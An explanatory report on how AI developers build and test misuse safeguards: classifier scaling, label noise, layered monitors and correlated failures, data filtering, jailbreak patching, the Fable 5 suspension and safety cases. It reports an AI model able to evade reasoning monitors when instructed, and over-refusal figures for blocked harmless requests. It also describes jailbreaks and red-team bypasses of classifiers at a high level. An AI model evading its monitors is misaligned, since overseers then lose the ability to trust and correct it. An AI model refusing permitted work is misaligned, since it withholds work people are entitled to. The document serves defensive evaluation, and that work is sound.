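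Researchers who predict the performance of language models fit curves of the same form and have the same difficulty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial example in which two curves fitted the data almost equally well but gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given performance that differed 75-fold. On four published sets of real training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard method gave estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend calculating the full range of predictions from all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. Datasets of training runs often have a few dozen measurements, while the invented developer has four.

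The usual check is to hold back the largest classifier's result, fit the curve to the other results and see whether it predicts the one held back. Both *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommend this. In the invented case, the curve with a floor predicts 6.0% at size 64 and the curve without one predicts 5.0%. The check can't show which curve is right, because this 1-point difference is smaller than the 2-point margin of error on the measured rate.

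### What a floor depends on

Even an exact estimate of the floor would not show that the remaining misses are unavoidable. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) fitted a curve of this form to the errors of translation models at Baidu, varying the amount of training data while keeping each model's size fixed. Their floor was the error at which a model ran out of capacity, so a larger model could lower it. In the invented case, model size varies and the data stay fixed, so more data might lower the floor.

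A common version of the formula, which Mlodozeniec and Frei also use, includes both:

$$m(N,D) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data and $E$ is the error that neither can remove. If $D$ is fixed, the last term is constant, and a curve fitted to size alone includes it in the floor. For example, a fitted floor of 4% could consist of 1% that no classifier can avoid on this input and 3% that more data would remove.

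Hestness and colleagues expected progress on real tasks to stop eventually, because some inputs are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. They saw this in toy problems but never reached that point in a real application. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) adds that some kinds of data don't produce power laws, so a power-law formula may not suit every classifier.

### Reading the misses

To find the cause of a floor, the developer has to examine the missed items and change one thing at a time.

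| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists call a "missed" item harmless | Wrong label | Correct the test and training labels |
| Specialists disagree about an item | Unclear or disputed rule | Clarify the rule or decide the dispute |
| Specialists need more of the conversation | Missing context | Give the classifier that text |
| New examples of the missed kind help at fixed size | Thin data | Collect more of them |
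| Only larger classifiers learn the distinction | Too little capacity | Use a larger classifier, perhaps in a cascade |
| The gain disappears on new attacks | Distribution shift | Train on more varied attacks and test again |
| No available text settles the answer | Irreducible error | Find out who is asking, or accept the errors |

Reading the 30 items takes far less work than training another classifier, so it makes sense to read them first. Suppose all four classifiers missed 22 of the 30. Those 22 probably account for most of the floor. Each of the other eight was caught by at least one smaller classifier, so those eight may lie near the threshold.

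An item that all four classifiers miss may still be possible to classify, because they learned from the same examples and may have the same blind spot. Unrelated models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

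### Whether specialists agree

Next, two specialists separately read the 22 items, using the written rule and only the text the classifier received. Suppose they find that 4 items are harmless and mislabeled, and they disagree about 3. They can't judge another 5 without earlier messages. The last 10 are plainly harmful and concern one subject that hardly appears in the training data.

Removing the 4 mislabelled items lowers the largest classifier's miss rate from 6% (30 of 500) to 5.2% (26 of 496). That is most of the gain the developer expected from a classifier four times as large. The specialists should also reread a sample of the items that the classifier caught, because correcting labels among the misses alone can only lower the miss rate.

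Labels on difficult prompts are often doubtful. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts that a group of classifiers had found hard to judge. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts. The annotators also disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on prompts that more than one person had labelled. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

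$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people each call half the prompts harmful, they agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree on 77.5%. Agreement on ordinary prompts would presumably be higher.

When harm is rare, two people can agree on most exchanges and still disagree about many of the harmful ones. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges, and one flagged 161 as harmful while the other flagged 103. They could have agreed on up to 94% of the exchanges, but the second person must have passed at least 58 (36%) of the 161 that the first flagged.

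Language models cost less than human judges, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct because they share mistakes. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five models judged requests for malicious code, and their agreement had an overall kappa of 0.876. Kappa fell to 0.775 on a collection with more ambiguous wording, where a developer most needs reliable labels.

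The remedy for the three disputed items depends on why the specialists disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous wording, and differences in values. Better quality control helps with mistakes, and a clearer rule helps with ambiguity. If the specialists understand the rule and still differ about what counts as harm, someone has to decide whose view the classifier should follow. A majority vote would produce a label in all these cases but wouldn't show why the specialists disagreed.

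### A thousand identical questions

Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same question and one of them plans to use the answer to hurt someone. A classifier that reads only the question gives all 1,000 copies the same score, so it can either flag them all, with 999 false positives, or flag none and miss the harmful one. Making the classifier larger cannot change these options.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, use the standard formula for the lowest possible error rate:

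$$\text{Err}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}\big].$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ is harmful, and the formula averages over all inputs. For the identical questions, it gives an error rate of $\min\{0.001, 0.999\}$, or 0.1%. A classifier that achieves this rate by flagging nothing misses every harmful request in the group, so a developer who cares mainly about misses has to report them separately. If misses are serious enough, the developer may prefer to flag all 1,000 questions, as with Fable 5's safety margin.

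To estimate irreducible error, Ushio and colleagues use the share of "harmful" labels among several for each item as an estimate of $\eta$. Too few labels make the error estimate too low. With one label per item, the error estimate is always zero. With three labels on an item that is equally likely to be labeled harmful or harmless, it averages 25% instead of 50%.

Distorted labels can make the estimate of the lowest possible error too high. In one image dataset, people labelled shrunken photographs, which were harder to recognise than the originals. The resulting estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing model. Labels from people who know too little chemistry could distort the estimate for a weapons classifier in the same way. Ushio and colleagues show how to correct such distortion if the labels still rank the items correctly and each item also has one label drawn from the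 true probabilities.

Neither more labels nor this correction would necessarily reveal the malicious person in the example. Ten specialists might all call the question harmless because it looks harmless, and the estimate would then be zero. A third label, for dual-use prompts, could help by letting a reviewer record that a text has both benign and malicious uses. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) and OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) both separate dual-use prompts from benign and malicious ones. But only information about the person asking could show which use is intended.

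### Changing the data or context at a fixed size

To address the ten harmful items it missed on one subject, the developer can collect more examples of that subject and retrain the size-16 classifier. A second copy should be trained with the same number of extra examples on other subjects, to show whether any gain comes from the subject or just from more data. Both copies need new thresholds that give the original false-positive rate, and new test items, because the developer chose the extra training examples after reading the ten misses.

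Targeted training can make up for a large difference in model size. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) asked Llama models to name the kind of harm in posts about mental health. With a few examples in the prompt, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 33% accuracy on three well-represented categories, and one with 70 billion averaged 84%. After further training, the small model reached 86%. But they didn't give the large model the same training, and the posts were very different from technical weapons content. A small amount of extra data may be enough, since Ferrao and colleagues trained competitive classifiers on their 1,275 difficult prompts.

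If the new examples don't help, the classifier may be too small to learn from them. The developer should repeat the test with a larger classifier before concluding that data can't solve the problem.

For the five items that needed earlier messages, the developer can give those messages to the same classifier. Anthropic made this kind of change with its exchange classifier, but also switched to a larger model for reading the answers.

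Suppose that, at size 16, the new examples let the classifier catch 8 of the 10 items and the added context lets it catch 4 of the 5. Its misses would then fall from 36 after the label corrections to 24, or 4.8%. The size-64 classifier missed 26 before any of these changes. A two-item difference is well within the noise, but the smaller classifier costs about a quarter as much to run, plus the cost of reading the extra messages.

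### New and adaptive attacks

An improvement on a fixed test set may not last once people try to evade the classifier. The developer can first test the classifier on attacks that nobody used in training it or choosing its threshold. A test set of short requests would not have revealed Google DeepMind's long-input failure, for example.

Then people or automated systems should attack each size of classifier directly, with the same access and the same amount of time. If they all attack the small classifier first, what they learn will make the large one look weaker than it is. Using a separate team for each size, or giving each team a random order, would reduce this problem.

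Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and real attempts are rarely independent. The hours attackers spend before finding the first universal jailbreak are therefore a useful second measure. If a larger classifier takes several teams much longer to break, that is better evidence that its size is worth paying for than another point on a fixed test.

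## Layers of safeguards and how their failures combine

When a larger classifier would not close a gap, or would cost too much to run, a developer can add other safeguards. The model itself can refuse harmful requests, a second monitor can check its answers, staff can ban accounts that keep making such requests, and the developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. How many harmful requests get past every layer depends on each layer's miss rate and on whether the layers miss the same requests.

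### Three layers that each miss 10%

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if three safeguards all miss it. If $M_i$ means that layer $i$ misses, the probability of success is

$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2).$$

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks defeat every layer, the second and third layers catch nothing the first missed, and 10% get through, as they would with one layer. Each layer's miss rate is 10% in both cases, so measuring the layers separately can't show which case applies.

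Most real systems probably lie somewhere in between, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose one attack in ten is well disguised, and each layer misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if the layers err independently within each group, the share that gets through is

$$0.1 \times 0.82^3 + 0.9 \times 0.02^3 \approx 5.5\%,$$

or 55 times the figure for full independence. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower it only to 4.5%.

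Extra layers also block more harmless requests. If any of three layers can block a request, and each flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the system blocks up to 0.3% of them.

A cascade counts as a single layer in this calculation, however many stages it has, because its later stages never receive content that the first one misses.

### OpenAI's tiers for biology

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives separate figures for each part of such a system. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and run code. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as able to help a novice cause severe biological harm.

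OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with biological weapons and to give no detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. It then added a two-stage cascade. A fast topic classifier checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the content under OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The cascade covers all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools.

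| Safeguard | Test set | Answered safely or caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own training | Hard prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% | – |
| Model's own training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% | – |
| Topic classifier | Text resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% of biology content | 73.7% |
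| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases with labels from biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the topic classifier forwards 96.0% of harmful content to the monitor and the monitor catches 83.8% of that, the cascade misses about 20% of harmful content. The model gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts. If the model and the cascade failed independently, about 2.4% of such prompts would produce a harmful answer that reached the user. If the cascade missed every unsafe answer, the figure would be 12.1%.

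Neither number predicts performance in real use, because the test sets differ and OpenAI chose them to be hard. The monitor's set includes jailbreaks that beat an earlier version of the monitor. The topic classifier's 96.0% is for biology in general, and the classifier might do better on openly dangerous biology or worse on disguised requests. More than a third of the monitor's flags on its test set were wrong, which OpenAI accepted in order to catch more harmful content. That share depends on how much of the test set was harmful, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for real users.

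The next layer is account enforcement, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to create a biological threat and ban them. To test this, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through the process. Every active red teamer landed in the review queue, and staff banned all of their accounts. But people who attack a system all day are easy to notice, and the test didn't measure how many patient attackers the reviewers would miss or how many honest biologists they would ban.

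Enforcement can be valuable even if it rarely stops a particular request, because attackers risk a ban with each failed attempt to find a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker fails 50 times before finding one, and each failure has an independent 5% chance of leading to a ban. The chance of getting through all 50 failures on one account is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Attackers who can easily open new accounts avoid much of this layer, and UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers avoided all of it because its accounts were exempt from bans.

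### The same system in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later version that adds classifiers reading the model's activations. Some of them screen for the topic alongside the older classifier, and a flag from either one sends the content to the reasoning monitor. This strengthens the topic screen, the stage where a cascade is most exposed. If two screens each missed 4% of relevant content independently, 0.16% would get past both. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while another system checks whether it is harmful.

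The model's own refusals also improved. In OpenAI's tests without any monitor, the share of severe biology requests that drew an unsafe response fell from 5.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.2% for Astra. For dual-use requests, it fell from 8.9% to 3.0%. Refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Multiplying OpenAI's 0.2% by any monitor's miss rate would have predicted almost no failures, but the system gave substantive answers to 17.1% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse.

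Much of that gap may come from different definitions of a safe response. OpenAI counts a cautious, high-level answer as safe, while SecureBio counts only blocks and answers without real substance. The two organisations may also disagree about which requests are dangerous. Even so, testing the whole system is more informative here than multiplying the layers' separate rates, because the test includes any failures the layers share.

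OpenAI has also linked its layers deliberately. When an account looks risky, the company can switch Astra to a stricter refusal policy that covers more dual-use requests. Weak signs of misuse detected by one layer then make another layer less likely to miss a harmful request.

### Which tests bear on independence

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible because layers that learn from different examples are less likely to have the same weaknesses, but they may still fail together. To measure how often they do, a developer would have to run the same attacks against both layers. If the model answered 100 of 1,000 attacks and the classifiers missed 100, about 10 attacks would get past both layers with independent failures, and as many as 100 could if the failures overlapped completely.

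The model and a monitor will probably miss some of the same requests, because a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may hide it from the monitor too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the source of the earlier threshold sweep, describes this problem in its title.

Studies more often report results for each safeguard separately than for the safeguards combined. In *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), training a model to refuse cut the success rate of attacks from 59.7% to 3.0%, and the best-balanced setting of a separate guardrail caught 60% of harmful content. With both in place, 1.2% of attacks would succeed if the guardrail also caught 60% of those that survived training, but the rate would stay at 3.0% if it caught none of them. An automated red-teaming test found no successful jailbreak, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about attackers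 who use other methods.

Human testing of ChatGPT agent gives mixed evidence on whether its layers of safeguards fail together. In 40 hours, FAR.AI found three weaknesses that got past some of the defences but not all, so the layers did not fail in identical ways. UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. It tested mainly on an older OpenAI model with an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of the agent. Its testers could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which ordinary attackers can't.

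These results are compatible because two layers can fail on mostly different requests in a fixed test set, as Anthropic's probe and external classifier did, and still share a few weaknesses that a skilled attacker searches for. A low correlation between failures on one set of attacks is therefore a poor basis for multiplying the layers' miss rates to estimate how often both will fail on another set.

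### Leaving the knowledge out of the model

Refusals and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge inside the model. A developer can instead run a classifier over the training text, remove what it flags and train a new model on the rest.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples, with and without filtering. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the relative reduction is

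$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The reduction is smaller than it sounds. If a model answers a share $k$ of the questions from knowledge and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. On that assumption, $k$ fell from about 12% to 8%. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true relative reduction could plausibly be between 28% and 39%. The unfiltered model had too little knowledge for the experiment to show how well filtering would work on a dangerous model. The filter caused no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities, including ordinary biology and chemistry.

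In Chen and colleagues' tests on synthetic documents, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, with an F1 of 0.96, just ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned one at 0.94. Surprisingly, on real training text, the small classifier worked better alone than with Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter even slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, which would make this another case in which distribution shift mattered more than size.

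In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models continue to lack knowledge that was removed from their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with dual-use biology filtered out. Their strongest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last phase of training, which added less than 1% to the computation. Neither filter visibly reduced unrelated abilities.

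The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, added after the main training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Because filtering changes the model itself, it still offers some protection after someone downloads or steals the model, whereas a classifier runs on the developer's computers and is left behind.

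Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker could easily run it longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also weak by current standards, and multiple-choice results can be misleading. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology test, so they removed questions that models could answer from the options alone.

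Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each one. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts, but it soon stopped working when the researchers trained the models further, even on harmless text from Wikipedia.

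Filtering and circuit breaking together therefore resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text defeated every defence in the study. As the researchers point out, someone who can find the text could also just read it, so the model may add little. A more capable model that could combine findings from many papers might add much more.

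Filtering the training data would limit what a model knows, but the model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, classifiers also check that text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this weakness of filtering deliberately, by letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge that others can't reach.

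### Repairing failures after release

Some attacks will get through any combination of layers, and the damage depends partly on how quickly the developer responds. OpenAI looks for new jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent on social media, through a bug bounty and in its own traffic. A team reproduces each one, confirms that the monitors missed it, and then patches the monitors, changes the policy or retrains the model.

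Before the agent's release, 16 of 179 red-team submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company fixed each one or decided on review that the content was permissible. It also patched all seven of UK AISI's universal attacks, though the institute had not yet tested the updated system. These counts don't show how long each repair took or whether a slightly different attack would have worked afterwards.

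OpenAI examined the second question for Astra's cyber safeguards. It retried old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them, and none produced a working exploit on a benchmark of known browser flaws. A search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI responded to those as well. The repairs seem to have blocked close variations of known attacks but not new kinds. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and Astra's more robust training may partly explain the resistance to old attacks.

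Fixing jailbreaks quickly limits how long attackers can use them. If a new universal jailbreak appears every 60 days and the developer fixes each one in three days, the system is vulnerable about 5% of the time, and an attacker who needs six weeks of help gets only three days at a time. But if the finder keeps a jailbreak secret, the developer won't start fixing it until a monitor detects the attack, which may not happen if the jailbreak also defeats the monitors.

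### When layers share a blind spot

Layers can protect less than they seem to if they rest on the same data or assumptions. OpenAI used a single taxonomy to train ChatGPT agent's refusals, build its monitors and choose accounts for review. If 5% of dangerous requests fell into categories that the taxonomy wrongly treats as safe, adding layers based on it would never bring the overall miss rate below 5%. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about some of the taxonomy's boundaries, and says it errs on the side of caution.

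Data filtering can have the same blind spot. Chen and colleagues chose a constitutional classifier as their filter, the type Anthropic uses to guard its deployed models. If both classifiers' constitutions omit a subject, the model learns about it in training and the deployed classifier doesn't flag users' questions about it. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers when it prepares training data.

Several layers may also depend on the same source of evidence. FAR.AI warned that ChatGPT agent's safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI has since found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Those tests concern a misbehaving model more than a malicious user, but this ability could weaken any safeguard that relies on the model's reasoning.

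The usual reply is that one failure isn't a catastrophe. In its account of GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a series of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the way. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, similarly argues that building a weapon with ChatGPT agent's help would probably take weeks or months of questions, which gives the developer time to notice. NTI bases this on OpenAI's own research, so it isn't independent support. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that, for cybersecurity, preventing attackers from combining the steps would remove most of the danger, provided that the classifiers are good enough at telling harmful uses from legitimate ones.

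Probabilities multiply along this chain as they do across layers. If a plan needs ten answers and each has an independent 50% chance of getting through, the plan succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. With a universal jailbreak that works on 90% of questions, it succeeds 35% of the time, and more often if the attacker can rephrase the questions that fail. The reply is therefore convincing for attackers who get an occasional lucky answer, but much weaker for one with a universal jailbreak. OpenAI in effect accepts this, since it made preventing universal jailbreaks the main aim of its biology safeguards.

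OpenAI's most direct test of the whole system was a set of one-hour quizzes on producing two biological threats. Participants had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology, and each took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one threat, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. The company cites the result as evidence that people can't gain much by collecting small pieces of information across sessions. An hour is too short to test that, because OpenAI's own threat model involves weeks or months of persistent questions.

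## Documenting a gap, repairing it or withholding the model

However many layers a developer adds, some harmful requests will still get an answer. The developer can release the model anyway and publish what it knows about the remaining misses. It can also repair the safeguards first, or withhold the model or some of its abilities from most users. Anthropic and OpenAI did all of these between June and September 2026, in one case after the US government intervened.

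### The misses Anthropic accepted in Fable 5

Fable 5's cyber safeguards include a cascade of a probe and a larger classifier. In the model's system card, Anthropic says it expects these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

Anthropic's main figure for the remaining misses comes from an automated attacker that it built on Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns per attempt to get a model to complete a short offensive task, and could go back after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic accepted the 5% because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use, and said it would keep trying to reduce the figure. This is reasonable if the tasks that got through were the simple ones, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they were.

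Outside testers also attacked the safeguards, in several cases on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar protection.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | No jailbreak |
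| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version | Success on one hard task |
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |

The bounty results are weaker evidence than they appear. At 100 attempts an hour, many of the public attempts must have been cursory, and participants could not automate their attacks or go back after a block. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests, but UK AISI got some within hours using its own methods. UK AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

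Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from biological and chemical weapons to be low. It said the risk from new kinds of weapon was higher than for any earlier model, but that it was significantly uncertain about this. It accepted the risk that a capable state would steal the unprotected model, partly because it did not think such states were prioritising the attempt and partly because it did not think the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

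The comparison with other models is a weak reason by itself. If every developer accepts any risk that its competitors already pose, none of them has a reason to stop, even when the shared level of risk is too high. Zvi Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's August risk report because it covers both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic's models add to what already exists.

### Fable 5's suspension

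Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and took it offline on 12 June. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cyber safeguards. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Moon's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

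According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had not heard about a national security threat before then. Amazon was also in an awkward position as both Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor. IBTimes UK could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request.

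They also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, Amazon had reached routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution, because Anthropic had set a much wider safety margin than in any earlier release. If so, the bypass would have given an attacker almost nothing new.

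But a bypass on mild content can still matter, because someone who finds one may be able to extend the method to worse content. UK AISI's testers had extended a jailbreak for single questions to parts of longer tasks in about two days. The government may reasonably have feared a similar extension here, although Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June.

To repair the gap, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and OpenAI's retests of Astra suggest that such repairs stop close variations of an attack more reliably than new kinds of attack. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily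 strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

An export control was also a poor match for the problem because the order covered only foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to comply without shutting the models down, an American attacker could still have used the bypass.

Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

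- how much the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared scale would have given the company and the government a more definite basis for their argument, but the companies drafting it would also be grading their own failures. The scores would be more credible if an outside body assigned them.

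### Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra before release. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

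OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It then judged the model safe enough to release, but initially limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Access would later widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the limit the same day. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) connects the new approach to the July incident in which models OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in that incident.

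On 3 September, OpenAI opened the rest of the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The restricted abilities are probably still present in the public version. OpenAI notes that Astra's exploit-building results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration, which suggests that the two differ in their safeguards rather than in the underlying model. If so, a jailbreak of the public version could reach the restricted abilities, and the classifiers still have to prevent it. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use deliberately difficult requests, the model by itself refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5%.

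Restricting access makes classification easier. If professional defenders have their own route to advanced help, as vetted biologists do at Anthropic, the public version can block nearly all such requests, though this also blocks honest users who lack special access. OpenAI expects its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run, and warns that they may interrupt work that doesn't appear directly related to security.

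Anthropic went further with an internal model known as Model 2. The company said in its August risk report that it had no plans to release the model externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This may not have been a safety decision, since Mowshowitz suggests that the model could be too dangerous to release or simply specialised for internal work. However, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. A developer in that position cannot reliably say how large the remaining risk is, so it has little to document.

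### How developers argue that a remaining risk is acceptable

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI developer. The developer first hires red teamers to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. It then uses that figure to model how many would-be attackers the effort would deter, and estimates how much harm remains. After release, it updates the estimate as new evidence arrives.

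A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose $N$ people a year want to carry out some kind of attack, and a share $q$ of them put in enough effort to get the AI system's help. If an attacker succeeds with probability $p_1$ with that help and $p_0$ without it, the system adds

$$N q\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

successful attacks a year. With 1,000 would-be attackers and success rates of 1% and 0.2%, an unprotected system ($q = 1$) adds 8 attacks. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours and only a tenth of the attackers persist, the system adds 0.8. If someone then posts a working jailbreak online and the share rises to 80%, it adds 6.4, although neither the model nor the classifier has changed.

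Unlike a success rate alone, this kind of argument connects red-team results to harm, but developers can measure only some of its inputs. A bug bounty can show that a jailbreak takes 40 hours, but nobody has good data on how many people plan biological attacks or how soon they give up. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand several days of expert attack. A safety case needs a target like this for attacker effort, but the company didn't publish the next step, which is to estimate the expected harm from that level of effort.

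UK AISI set out a more general procedure in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it will use and gathers evidence that they are sufficient. It also plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan justify releasing the model. If a developer doesn't state the requirement first, it can measure a 5% failure rate and then decide that 5% is acceptable.

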